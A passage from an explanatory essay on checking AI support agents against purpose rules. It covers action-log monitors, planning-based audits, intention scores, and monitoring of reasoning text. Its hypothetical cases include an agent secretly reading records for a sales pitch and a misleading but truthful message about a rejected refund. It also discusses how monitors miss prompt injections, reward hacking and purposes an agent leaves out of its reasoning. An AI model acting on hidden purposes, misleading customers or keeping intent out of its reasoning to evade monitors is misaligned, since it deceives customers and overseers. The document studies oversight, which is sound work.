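The ticket rule needs more work, because its wording mentions a goal. The shop could start by listing which records each type of ticket requires. A billing ticket might open the customer's orders and payments, and a delivery ticket her address and shipments. Let *listed* be true at a read if the record belongs to the customer on the ticket and the list includes it. Let *approved* be true once a supervisor has approved the read for this ticket. The shop could then replace the ticket rule with two others:

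G(read → (listed or approved))

G not export

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes an architecture for monitors of this kind and points out two mistakes to avoid in approval rules. An agent's statement that it has approval is not evidence of approval, so the approval proposition has to come from a trusted system. The approval event also has to identify the task, or approval for one ticket will look like approval for another.

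Every proposition in the new rules is visible, so the monitor can return "violated" at the first bad step and "satisfied" at shutdown without assuming anything about how the agent's goals show in its behaviour. It can also check a call before letting it run, so the shop can prevent a bad export instead of finding out about it later. For many shops this would be reason enough to adopt the rules.

But they are different rules and give different results on some runs, including Run B, the refund with the hidden sales purpose.

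| Run | What the agent does and why | Original rule | Action rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Reads the payment record to find a duplicate charge and to prepare a sales pitch | Broken | Satisfied |
| C | A parcel comes back at night, with no supervisor on duty. Reads the payment record, which is not on the delivery list, to find the customer's new address | Kept | Violated |
| D | The customer asks for a copy of her data. Reads the listed records and exports a file for her | Kept | Violated |
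| E | A supervisor approves a look at old orders to trace a missing item. Reads them for that and to choose a product to sell her | Broken | Satisfied |

The shop could repair the rules for runs C and D by adding payment addresses to the delivery list and allowing an export after a customer's request. Each exception would also permit some reads and exports that have a second purpose, but the shop may still think the exceptions are worthwhile.

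No such repair works for run B, because its actions are the same as those of run A, the honest refund. To catch run B, the shop would have to forbid its agent to look up a duplicate charge. Whenever an honest run and a breach have the same log, an action rule must either allow both or forbid both, so it misclassifies one of them.

Ferrando likewise notes that a gate forced to allow or block each request can keep out unsafe requests by blocking every ambiguous one, but may then block safe ones too. If the agent's other goal leaves no mark in the trace, every read is ambiguous, and a shop that wanted to be certain would have to forbid all reads.

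How often such errors occur depends on the agent and the rules. When Xiao and colleagues replayed their customer-service rules on recorded runs from 23 models, the false-alarm rate was below 1 per cent for 19 of them. Misses were more common. The monitor caught about 75 per cent of the 5,435 recorded runs that broke a procedure, and correcting its most influential label added only 0.3 percentage points. Most of the remaining misses came from gaps in the rules' coverage. These procedures concerned actions, so a rule about purpose would probably do worse.

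Their test on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads, is a closer parallel to run B. The monitor reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0 to 5.3 per cent. Most of the attacks it missed involved no malicious tool call. In 18 per cent of the missed attacks, however, the agent made a harmful call whose arguments were all legitimate values, so nothing in them gave the monitor a reason to block it.

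### What deception loses in the rewrite

Some requirements may lose their point when someone rewrites them over actions, and the ban on deception is the hardest case. Take the agent that tells a customer her refund has gone through when the payment system rejected it. If the log includes tool results, the shop can require

G(tell → reported)

where *tell* means that the agent says the refund has gone through, and *reported* means that the refund tool has reported success. This does quite well on the two runs from before. The agent that received a false success report passes, and the agent that saw the rejection fails. The rule uses the evidence the agent received as a stand-in for what it believed.

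Suppose the agent sees the rejection and writes, "I submitted your refund today, and refunds usually take five days." Both statements are true, but the agent chose them so that the customer would think the money was on its way and close the chat. The message complies with the rule because the agent never said that the refund had gone through. The shop could add a rule that the agent must report every rejection, but there are endless ways to mislead someone with true sentences, and a list covers only those somebody thought of. A list of permitted reads is easier to complete because the shop has a limited number of record types.

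An agent that overlooked the rejection by mistake also fails the rewritten requirement. The shop may not mind, since the customer is misinformed either way. In a 2024 case that Alamdari and colleagues cite, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for false statements by its chatbot. A company in that position has good reason to want a rule about accuracy, whether or not it cares about honesty.

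But the difference between a mistake and a lie matters for what the shop does next. If the agent misread a tool's output, the shop can fix the output format. If it lied, the shop has reason to doubt everything else the agent has told customers, including messages that broke no rule. A monitor that checks only accuracy gives the same result in both cases.

Even Singh did not drop sincerity. In his definition, informing someone that p also creates a commitment that the speaker believes p:

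C(x, y, x believes p)

He accepts that nobody in an open system can safely determine whether another agent is sincere, although a listener might catch a speaker who makes contradictory statements at about the same time. Insincerity therefore breaches a public commitment, but others often cannot detect it. In an example protocol, he makes part of sincerity checkable by requiring a seller to quote the same price to every buyer within a given period. This rule catches a seller that quotes different prices, but not one that lies consistently.

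### Whether an untestable rule protects anyone

Defenders of action rules can reply that an agent harms people only through what it does. If the agent in run B never exports the record or sends its pitch, the customer may never notice a difference. They would add that a rule nobody can test gives her no protection.

The point about harm is largely right, and it is a good reason to adopt the export ban whatever else the shop does. The argument is weaker when the harmful action looks like a harmless one. The agent in run B might later recommend an upgrade in what reads like ordinary advice, and an action rule could stop that only by banning recommendations. Some privacy rules also apply even if no harm follows, such as the purpose restrictions in hospital and bank policies, which make improper use of a record a breach in itself.

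A rule can influence an agent even without a monitor, so the claim that an untestable rule protects nobody is too strong. In the experiment by Xiao and colleagues, putting the procedures in the prompt raised the share of forbidden tasks blocked from 32 to 94 per cent, even though nothing enforced them. But the effect was much smaller with the weaker agent, and the researchers could measure it only because the procedures were testable. If the shop tells its agent to read records only for the ticket, the agent may well behave more as the shop wants, but the shop can't determine from the action log how much more.

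Testable rules may also crowd out the others. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier that can check a thousand written criteria in under two seconds. The paper leaves out rules whose compliance nobody can judge from the trace. For the rest, the verifier returns "N/A" both when a criterion does not apply and when the trace cannot settle it, although the paper notes that an unsettled criterion may need escalation. An operator who reads "N/A" as "nothing to worry about" would overlook the unsettled criteria.

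The shop would make a similar mistake if it kept the sentence "our agent reads customer records only to resolve tickets" in its privacy policy and cited the action monitor as proof. The policy should instead state what the monitor can prove, which is that the agent read only listed or approved records and exported nothing.

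## The view that intentions can be inferred from actions

Action rules give the wrong answer on run B, in which the agent reads a payment record both to refund a duplicate charge and to prepare a sales pitch. The shop could instead keep its original rule, "read a customer record only to resolve the current ticket", and infer the agent's goal from its actions. This requires no access to the model's inner workings, and people already judge each other's intentions this way.

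### Judging purpose by conduct

A hospital auditor cannot directly observe why a physician opened a neighbour's medical record, but she can check whether the neighbour was a patient, whether the physician ordered any tests and whether treatment followed. If nothing in his work explains the access, she will probably conclude that he was just curious. Software can do some of this checking. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012), in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, mention Fair Warning, a company that sells hospitals automated services for detecting privacy breaches.

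Some laws also depend on intent. US law bans spoofing in futures markets, which means placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone trades against it. A spoofer might place a large order to buy, wait for the price to rise, sell at the higher price and then cancel the large order. Honest traders also cancel orders when the market moves, so an investigator can learn much more from a long series of orders than from a single cancellation. If a trader cancels a large order within a fraction of a second every time their small order on the other side goes through, a change of mind is a poor explanation. The investigator might also look for evidence beyond the orders, such as the trading program's source code or the trader's instructions to the programmer.

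The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed a theory of this kind of judgement, the intentional stance. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) illustrates it with a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps us predict what bears will do as the climate changes. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) adds that Dennett treats talk of intentions as one level of explanation, which we use when a system is too complex to explain through its physics or its design.

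If Dennett is right, to have a goal is to behave in ways that attributing the goal predicts well. Behaviour is then more than indirect evidence of a goal, and the action trace is the right thing for a monitor to read.

Most software that enforces purpose rules attaches a purpose to each job role or piece of data and checks that the labels match, rather than inferring intentions from actions. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies*, a 2015 paper on such rules, lists the lack of any meaning behind these labels among the most serious problems in the field. Another approach compares each database request with earlier requests for the same stated purpose and flags the unusual ones. Tschantz and colleagues point out that this approach can miss breaches and raise false alarms, and that it does not explain what makes a request serve a purpose.

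### Comparing a log with the best plans

Tschantz and colleagues define purpose in terms of planning. An auditor cannot observe the planning, but she can work out what someone planning well for a given purpose would have done and compare those actions with the log.

She first builds a Markov decision process, a standard model of planning under uncertainty. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each action. Here the reward measures how well an action serves one purpose, such as treatment. A strategy σ picks an action for every state. With t for the probabilities and r for the reward, its value from state s is

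V(σ, s) = r(s, σ(s)) + γ Σ t(s, σ(s))(s′) V(σ, s′)

The value is the reward for the next action plus γ times the average value of the states it may lead to, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The discount makes a delayed reward worth less. An optimal strategy has the highest possible value from every state.

Their example is the physician who sometimes sends X-rays to his own private practice. In the model, an X-ray shows the problem clearly with probability 0.9, in which case the physician can diagnose it at once. Otherwise he has to send the X-ray to the practice, whose test leads to a diagnosis with probability 0.8. A diagnosis earns a reward of 12.

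With a discount factor of 0.9, diagnosing immediately from a clear X-ray is worth 12, while sending the X-ray first and diagnosing a step later is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. So no optimal strategy for treatment sends a clear X-ray. If the X-ray is unclear, sending it is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64, and every alternative is worth nothing.

The discount does not exclude pointless actions after the last reward, such as sending the X-ray again once the diagnosis is complete. These actions do not reduce the total reward, so a strategy that includes them can still be optimal. The method therefore discards any optimal strategy that is the same as another one except for pointless actions added at the end.

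The auditor now compares the behaviours that could have produced the log with those that the remaining strategies could produce. If the two sets do not overlap, nobody who planned well for treatment alone would have left this log. In the first of two test cases, the physician sent a clear X-ray to his practice and then made the diagnosis. The sets do not overlap, so the auditor concludes that he broke the rule that he may share records only for treatment.

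In the second case, the X-ray was unclear. The physician sent it to his practice and made the diagnosis, exactly as the best plan for treatment requires. The audit is inconclusive because he might also have sent the X-ray for the fee. As with the two runs that have the same observations, treatment could explain the referral, but the log doesn't rule out other explanations.

Tschantz and colleagues go further and claim that the same complete strategy is optimal for both treatment and profit. The rewards they give do not quite support this. In their profit model, the practice earns a fee of 9 for clear X-rays too, so a physician who cared only about money would send every X-ray. An auditor who looked at many patients would catch him. But if the insurer paid only for referrals that the patient needed, which is how they describe the insurance elsewhere, both purposes would call for the same referrals,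 and looking at more patients would not help the auditor.

The result depends on how the rule is phrased:

| Rule | Log fits no optimal plan for the named purpose | Log fits an optimal plan for it |
|---|---|---|
| Only for treatment | Violated | Inconclusive |
| Not for profit | Satisfied | Inconclusive |

For an "only for" rule, such as the ticket rule, the method can return "violated" but never "satisfied". Tschantz and colleagues consider it practically impossible to prove compliance with such a rule, because in any realistic setting some other purpose could explain the same actions. This does not trouble them much, since a physician whose log fits the best plan for treatment has at least treated the patient properly. Defenders of action rules make the same reply about harm. But proper treatment does not show that the physician followed the rule.

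They also suggest that an auditor with little time, when checking a "not for profit" requirement, should investigate a log only if profit explains it and no permitted purpose does. A physician with a good medical explanation will always be able to give it, so investigating him is unlikely to achieve much.

### When a mismatch proves a breach

At the support desk, the method would catch an agent that reads a customer's payment history when she has only asked about opening hours, because no good plan for that ticket includes reading it. But this conclusion holds only if the shop's model of the task is correct and the agent plans optimally within it.

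The agent that opened the wrong Maria Lopez's record kept the rule, but the audit would return "violated", because opening that record did nothing to resolve the ticket and so the log fits no optimal plan. The shop could repair the model by including what the agent knew at the time. In *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing later moved to a kind of model in which the planner sees only part of the state of the world. The shop would then need to know what the agent believed, which is another hidden fact.

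Mixed purposes cause a different problem. The audit is based on a model of a planner with one purpose, but in the 2011 report that preceded this work, Tschantz and colleagues observe that most people pursue several at once and choose plans that serve as many as possible. A physician who cares about both treatment and money may follow a plan that is best for neither alone. His log could then match no optimal plan for profit, and the audit would clear him of violating a "not for profit" requirement even though money influenced what he did.

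The method can still help a shop or hospital write its action rules. Tschantz and colleagues applied it to a regional network that lets physicians read the records of patients they may never meet. A physician with free time can read such a record or study the general medical literature, which helps with every patient. In their simulations, reading the record of a patient with a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming in served treatment only if it improved her care about 9,700 times as much as studying would. The network could therefore forbid reading a record unless the patient is much more likely than average to come in. The shop could derive its list of permitted reads in the same way from a model of its support desk.

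Computing time limits the size of the models that can be audited this way. The simulated physicians remembered only their last two or three actions. With two, the model had 1,088 states and one audit took at most 27 seconds. With three, it had 16,250 states and an audit could take 70 minutes on a small laptop of the time. Modern computers are faster, but a support desk has far more states.

### What people mean by a purpose

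Tschantz and colleagues also checked whether their definition matches ordinary usage. They asked people online about a hospital whose policy allows staff to share a patient's record with an outside specialist only for treatment. In every version of the story, a case worker shares the record. The versions differ in whether her plan was to treat the patient or to cut the hospital's costs, and in whether the specialist succeeded. The table gives the share of the 187 valid respondents who thought she had obeyed the policy.

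| Her plan | Treatment succeeded | Treatment failed |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the patient | 97% | 95% |
| Reduce costs | 24% | 17% |

Respondents' judgments depended heavily on the case worker's plan and little on whether she succeeded. The story told them the plan, so they did not have to infer it. In the left-hand column, she does the same thing and gets the same result in both cases, yet most respondents thought she kept the rule in one and broke it in the other. They applied the rule to her plan, which an action log would not contain. The paper cautions that mentioning plans in the story may have prompted people to think in those terms.

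### Measuring how hard an agent works towards an outcome

The audit makes a yes-or-no comparison with optimal plans, which is a strict standard for an agent that plans fairly well but not perfectly. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) replaces this comparison with a score, in order to judge whether a self-driving car that hit a pedestrian had behaved as if it meant to.

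They also use a Markov decision process, but instead of a reward they choose an outcome, such as a collision. A technique called probabilistic model checking then computes three probabilities exactly for any state s. P_max is the probability of the outcome under the policy most likely to bring it about, P_min is the probability under the policy least likely to do so, and P_π is the probability under the agent's own policy. A policy is the same thing as a strategy above, a choice of action for every state. The first measure is the scope of agency:

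σ(s) = P_max − P_min

It shows how much difference the agent could have made. The second is the intention quotient:

ρ(s) = (P_π − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

The quotient shows how much of that difference the agent used. A quotient of 1 means nothing could have made the outcome more likely, and 0 means nothing could have made it less likely. In his later thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), Cano Córdoba shortens the name of the first measure to "agency".

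Suppose the shop suspects that its agent goes out of its way to look at customers' order histories. The outcome is that the agent sees the history while handling a ticket. The most inquisitive policy would succeed with probability 0.8, because the system sometimes refuses access. The least inquisitive policy that still resolves tickets would see it with probability 0.1, because a few tickets require it. The shop's agent sees it with probability 0.73. Then

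agency = 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7

quotient = (0.73 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 0.9

The least inquisitive policy has to resolve tickets because a policy that does nothing would be an unfair comparison. Cano Córdoba and colleagues likewise exclude cars that stop when no pedestrian is near.

In the experiments, agency of at least 0.5 counted as evidence of intentional behaviour if the quotient was at least 0.75, and as evidence of non-intentional behaviour if the quotient was 0.25 or less. Anything else counted as not enough evidence. With agency of 0.7 and a quotient of 0.9, the support agent shows evidence of working towards viewing the order history.

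A run passes through many states, so the method averages agency over all of them, and averages the quotient with more weight on states where agency was high. Say the support agent passes through a second state with agency 0.1 and quotient 0.2. The quotient for the run is

(0.7 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2) / (0.7 + 0.1) ≈ 0.81

This is still above 0.75. But average agency is now 0.4, below the threshold, so the result becomes "not enough evidence". The agent behaved suspiciously when it had a choice, but it had hardly any choice for half of the run.

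### When one run is too weak

In the study's collision, a parked truck hid the pedestrian and the road was slippery, so the car could do little to avoid or cause the accident. The car's quotient was 0.73, but its agency was only 0.18.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore asked what the same car would have done in similar situations. They varied how slippery the road was and where, how cautious the pedestrian was, and whether the truck blocked the view. They generated these counterfactual runs five at a time, averaged the scores, and stopped when the evidence was sufficient. After 20 runs, agency had risen to 0.50 and the quotient to 0.84. Under their method, these scores were evidence that the car had acted to hit the pedestrian.

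Two other driving policies then went through the same scenario. One reached a quotient of 0.14 after 25 counterfactual runs, which is evidence that it was not trying to hit anyone. The other settled at about 0.53, and the procedure reached its limit of 100 runs without a verdict. The three cars had been almost indistinguishable in the original collision.

Counterfactual runs make this method much stronger than reading a log, but the investigator needs the car's policy to compute what the car would have done, and a log of one accident does not contain the policy. This is easier for the support desk, because the shop can give its agent invented tickets even if it rents the model. A language model may respond differently each time, so the shop would have to repeat every ticket often enough to estimate the probabilities of the agent's responses. It would also need a model of the support desk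 that captures everything relevant, and Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that such models are often unavailable.

A high quotient can also mislead. A car that drives fast to arrive early makes collisions more likely, so it might score high for collisions without intending to cause them. The quotient measures how closely behaviour fits an outcome, so it cannot distinguish an intended result from an expected side effect. Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim to provide only incomplete evidence of intention, partly because their model does not include what the car believed.

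The method has a further gap for the ticket rule. The score of 0.9 suggests that the support agent works to see order histories, but doesn't show why. The agent might be very thorough about refunds or want to sell upgrades. The shop could choose a sales pitch as the outcome instead, but if the agent cannot send one in its present job, agency is zero and the method cannot return a result.

### Whether more behaviour would settle the goal

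The shop could collect more logs and try to infer the agent's reward function from its behaviour, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. Cano Córdoba and colleagues, citing Ng and Russell (2000), suggest this as a way to study agents whose programs are not available. But many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so even with more logs the shop might not learn exactly what the agent wants.

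Some of the alternatives are trivial. A reward of zero for every action fits any log, because it makes every policy optimal. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best. Other alternatives matter a lot to the shop. Suppose the agent gets 10 points for resolving a ticket, loses 1 point for the time each read takes, and gains *w* points for learning what a customer buys. The agent could have no interest in what customers buy (*w* = 0) or a weak interest (*w* = 0.5).

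| Ticket | Value of reading, *w* = 0 | Value of reading, *w* = 0.5 | What both agents do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate charge, cannot be resolved without the record | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1 + 0.5 = 9.5 | Read |
| Opening hours, record not needed | −1 | −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 | Do not read |

The second agent has a sales interest in every record it opens, but it opens only records that the first agent would also open. Even a million tickets of these two kinds would not be enough to tell the agents apart.

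The shop can learn more if it chooses the situations. It could make reads quicker, so that the penalty for each is only 0.3 points, and send the agent more questions about opening hours. The agent with the sales interest would then read the record, because doing so would gain it 0.2 points, while the other agent would not. The shop could even measure *w* by varying the penalty to find the point at which the agent starts to read. It would still not learn the scale of the rewards, since an agent with all its rewards doubled would switch at the same point. But the ticket rule depends on whether *w* is zero, not on the scale, and detecting a very small *w* would require a very small penalty.

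Inferring an agent's intentions from tests works only if the agent plans well and pursues the same goals in the tests as it does with real customers. An agent that reads a record to answer a question about opening hours might want to sell something, or it might only want to resolve the ticket and be bad at working out how. In the extreme case, an agent that always picks the worst action for its goal behaves exactly like one that always picks the best action for the opposite goal, so the shop could not devise a behavioural test that distinguishes them.

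That explanation is implausible for a working support agent, but ruling it out requires an assumption about how well the agent plans. Measuring the agent's abilities separately can support such an assumption. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a proposal by Everitt and colleagues (2025) to test a language model's abilities in controlled tasks, compute the best behaviour for an agent with those abilities, and compare that with what the model does. If the support agent reliably answers simple questions without looking anything up when told to, incompetence becomes a poor explanation for its extra reads. Even this assumes that the agent tried its best on the ability tests, which is a claim about its goals.

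### Predicting an agent in a new environment

The shop may not need to know the agent's goal exactly if it can predict from the logs what the agent will do next. Bellot and colleagues worked out how much an observer can learn from an agent's past behaviour about its decisions in a new environment. Their main results rest on the generous assumption that the agent always chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to its own model of the world. They also assume that this model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where the agent was observed, which they call grounding. Finally, they assume that the observer sees how much utility the agent gets and has data on the results of every available decision.

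The agent in the example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Its utility is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise. The hospital wants to use it for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a particular value. In the existing data, 40 per cent of patients already had that value. Treatment 1 worked for all of them, and treatment 0 worked for half of them, which is 20 per cent of all patients.

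For those 40 per cent, the new drug changes nothing. For the other 60 per cent, nobody has seen what either treatment does once the drug has changed their blood pressure, and the AI could believe anything about it. It might believe that treatment 1 would fail for all of them and treatment 0 would work for all of them. Its expected utility would then be 0.4 for treatment 1 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 for treatment 0. Write P₁ and P₀ for the probabilities under each treatment, Z = 1 for the blood pressure value and Y = 1 for a good result. The smallest possible advantage of treatment 1 in the AI's view is

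P₁(Z = 1, Y = 1) − [P₀(Z = 1, Y = 1) + 1 − P₀(Z = 1)] = 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4

If the AI believes the reverse about the 60 per cent, treatment 1 has an advantage of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The true advantage could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. This range is narrower than the −1 to 1 possible without the data, but the observer still cannot rule out either treatment.

The formula lets the observer exclude treatment 0 only if the observed advantage of treatment 1 exceeds the share of patients whose situation is new. Here the advantage is 0.2 and the share is 0.6, so the observer cannot exclude treatment 0. If 90 per cent of patients had already had that blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, the advantage would be 0.45 and the share 0.1, and the observer could be sure that the AI would choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues prove that this limit is exact, meaning that whenever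 the condition fails for both treatments, two world models fit all the data but imply different choices of treatment.

Data from several environments narrow the range, which supports testing the agent in varied situations. The range widens under weaker assumptions. For example, when one calculation assumed that the AI's beliefs matched the observed probabilities only approximately, the smallest advantage fell from −0.4 to −0.55. If the AI knows that something about the environment has changed but not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision, regardless of the data.

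The assumption about utility matters most for intention requirements. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that pursues its own version of patient health instead of the measure the hospital records. If the AI's version agrees with at least 90 per cent of the recorded good results, the data still provide some information. If the observer knows nothing about how the two relate, the range returns to its full width. A shop checking the ticket rule starts from this position, because it is trying to find out the agent's real goal.

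They also examine the requirement that an AI intend to be fair, which they take to mean that, in the AI's own model of the world, a person's result would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. They prove that any observed behaviour is compatible with a perfectly fair intention, so an observer can never show that the AI intends to be unfair. Any observed behaviour is also compatible with intentions far from fair, so she can never show that the AI's intention is even close to fair.

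The limit will matter most to the shop when it gives its agent new tools. Thousands of logs from a desk without an export function are little help in predicting what the agent will do once it has one. Logs from tests with a dummy export function would be much more useful.

### Whether there is a fact to find

Rajcic and Søgaard raise the more basic objection that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the result always depends on how the researcher models the agent. They discuss a definition by MacDermott and colleagues (2024) that closely follows Dennett. Under this definition, an agent is goal-directed towards something to the extent that we can predict its decisions well by assuming it is optimizing for that thing. The usual example is a mouse in a maze that keeps moving towards a piece of cheese.

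Some objections concern odd cases. If the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good for finding it, so a wandering mouse perfectly fits the hypothesis that it is looking for cheese. MacDermott and colleagues exclude these cases with a rule that a system cannot be goal-directed towards something it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that technical repairs can deal with most such cases. The scope of agency also helps exclude these cases, because it is zero when the agent's choices make no difference.

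Their point about detail is harder to answer. The mouse might want cheese, this piece of cheese, cheese now, or just to stop being hungry, and all of these goals predict the same path through the maze. New experiments, such as swapping the cheese for another kind, can separate some of them, but each result leaves finer distinctions to test. With several agents, the problem grows. A mouse that sees another walk away from the cheese has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the calculations soon become impractical. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They would rather study how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations.

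The ticket rule has the same problem with detail. An agent might want just to resolve the ticket, or to resolve it so that the customer stays loyal or buys more. The shop probably accepts the loyalty goal but not the sales goal, but "only to resolve the ticket" doesn't specify which further goals are allowed. The shop has to specify this before it can check the rule by any method.

One practical reply is that a measure can be useful even if goals are elusive in theory, as long as its users state their assumptions and apply it in suitable settings. Rajcic and Søgaard accept this reply. The shop does not need the one true description of its agent's goals. If the hypothesis that the agent has a sales interest correctly predicts that it will read records it does not need whenever reading them takes little effort, the shop has good reason to act on that hypothesis, just as an auditor would with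 a physician who refers every clear X-ray to himself.

But a goal that predicts well must also predict what the agent would do in situations it has not yet faced. Runs A and B have the same log, yet the two goals predict different behaviour if the agent gets the chance to send a sales pitch. Treating goals as predictors therefore gives the rule a clear meaning, but the log alone is not enough to tell whether the agent followed the rule. The shop also needs either tests or an assumption about how the agent would behave in other situations.

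A sales interest could be so weak that it would never change the agent's actions in any situation. On Dennett's view, the rule would then forbid nothing, because descriptions of the agent with and without the interest predict the same actions. On the planning definition, the agent still breaks the rule if the interest was part of how it chose to read the record. The survey suggests that most people use the planning definition. A shop that also uses it needs evidence of how the agent made the choice, which the agent's behaviour cannot provide.

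## The view that reasoning text should count as an observation

Many agents now use reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they act. Suppose the support agent writes, before it opens a record, "find the duplicate charge, and see what she buys so I can offer an upgrade later". The shop then has evidence of how the agent decided to open the record, which the action log cannot provide.

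Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue for using this evidence in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper with about forty authors from AI companies, research organisations and universities. They point out that training usually rewards a reasoning model for its final result and does not directly reward or punish the reasoning it writes along the way. The reasoning text may therefore contain things that training discourages in the model's answers, such as an intent to misbehave.

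### Necessity and propensity

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a model to put its reasoning into words. The first is that some tasks require it. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. A result computed in a late layer can reach an earlier one only if the model writes a token and reads it back. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps of reasoning the model can do in sequence without writing anything. For a task that needs more steps, the model has to use the text as working memory.

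The other reason is propensity, meaning that a model often writes out its reasoning even on easier tasks it could manage without the text. A person has to write down intermediate results to multiply two eight-digit numbers, but may mutter the sum out of habit when working out a tip.

A monitor can learn from reasoning text whether the model needed to write it or wrote it from habit, but only necessity gives a reason to expect the relevant reasoning to be there. If a model did a task that it could not have done without writing down certain steps, those steps are in the text. A model that writes only from habit could have left them out and acted the same way. The shop can measure how often its agent writes the steps down, but a different prompt or a new version of the model might change that.

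Even when a model needs to write out reasoning to complete a hard task, the text is only guaranteed to contain some of that reasoning, and Korbak and colleagues accept that the incriminating part might be missing. People also have to be able to understand what the model wrote. Korbak and colleagues argue that people usually can, because models learn from human writing and tend to use words as people do.

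The ticket rule is difficult for the argument from necessity because an agent can break the rule with so little thought. In run B, the agent reads the record for the refund and also for a later sales pitch, but the sales purpose adds no step that it must work out before the read. An agent that picked the best prospects from hundreds of tickets and timed its offers to each would have far more to work out, and it might then have to write some of the plan in its reasoning text. So the argument is strongest for elaborate schemes. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe risks probably require this kind of planning, but they leave the question open.

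A measure from Google DeepMind has the same gap. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to score reasoning text for legibility, meaning whether a person can follow it, and coverage, meaning whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. Several frontier models scored highly on difficult benchmarks. But a person needs only the reasoning about the duplicate charge to reach the refund in run B, so the text could have perfect coverage and still leave out the sales purpose.

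Singh objects that a designer could comply with a sincerity rule just by adding a comment to the program. This objection only partly applies to reasoning text, because a comment has no effect on what a program does, while a model's reasoning text is part of the input from which it produces its next action. Reasoning text is therefore a better candidate for evidence, though it may not describe what produced the action.

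### Turning passages into propositions

The shop could add the reasoning text to a temporal-logic monitor like Alamdari and colleagues' by giving its labeller each action together with everything the agent wrote since the previous action.

Two propositions are enough for the ticket rule. Let *adopted* be true at a step if the text commits the agent to reading the record for a purpose other than the current ticket. Let *dropped* be true if the text gives that purpose up. The monitor also needs an operator that looks backwards. "p since q" is true if q held now or at some earlier step and p has held at every step after that, up to now. The proposition *stated*, which says that the agent's text gives another purpose for the read, then becomes

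stated = (not dropped) since adopted

and the rule over the text is

G(read → not stated)

The backward-looking operator "since" matters because the agent might write down its sales plan when it opens the ticket and not mention it again before the read. A labeller that looked only at the last few lines would miss the plan. With "since", the purpose still counts as held until the agent drops it, much like a persistent goal in Cohen and Levesque's theory.

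In run A, the honest refund, and in run B, the monitor's result now depends on what the agent writes before step 2.

| Run | Text before the read | *stated* at the read | Text formula at shutdown | Ticket rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "She reports a double charge. I'll check her payments." | False | Satisfied | Kept |
| A, with a rejected idea | "I could look for an upgrade to sell her, but that isn't allowed. I'll just check her payments." | False | Satisfied | Kept |
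| B, purpose written | "I'll check her payments and note what she buys for an upgrade offer." | True | Violated | Broken |
| B, purpose not written | "She reports a double charge. I'll check her payments." | False | Satisfied | Broken |

The reasoning text distinguishes run A from run B only when the agent writes down its purpose. The verdicts in the fourth column are about the text formula. Applying them to the ticket rule requires the two assumptions set out earlier, that stated purposes are real and that the text never omits a purpose.

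The second row shows why labelling is harder here than in a tool log. A search for the word "upgrade" would flag an agent that considered a sale and decided against it. The labeller also has to read the ticket, because if the customer asked about upgrades, checking what she owns is part of resolving it.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) separates two ways in which such a labeller can fail. It compares an ideal monitor, which knows the system perfectly, with a practical one built from approximations. Even the ideal monitor fails if the text lacks the information, and the practical one can also fail to extract information that is there. The paper measures what the text adds as

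δ = α_CoT − α_Prompt

where the two terms are the accuracy of an ideal monitor that reads the reasoning text and of one that reads only the prompt.

Suppose 5 in every 100 reads have a second purpose, the agent's text reveals 4 of the 5 and never wrongly suggests one, and the tickets don't help identify them. A monitor that sees only the prompt does best by always answering "ticket only", which is right 95 per cent of the time. A monitor that reads the text is right 99 per cent of the time. Because breaches are rare, δ is only 0.04, even though the second monitor catches four in five breaches and the first catches none.

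### Detection with and without the text

Korbak and colleagues cite a March 2025 study by Baker and others at OpenAI as evidence that monitors that read a model's reasoning can catch misbehaviour more effectively than monitors that see only its actions. The study was about reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing the task. When models do this, their reasoning text often contains explicit phrases such as "Let's hack".

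*Monitoring Monitorability*, a later OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, made the comparison across many more tasks. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict some property of an agent's behaviour. Unlike "monitorable" in the formal sense, this is an empirical score for an agent and a monitor together. For example, an agent that reasons openly in French scores badly with a monitor that can't read French.

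They score a monitor by multiplying two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

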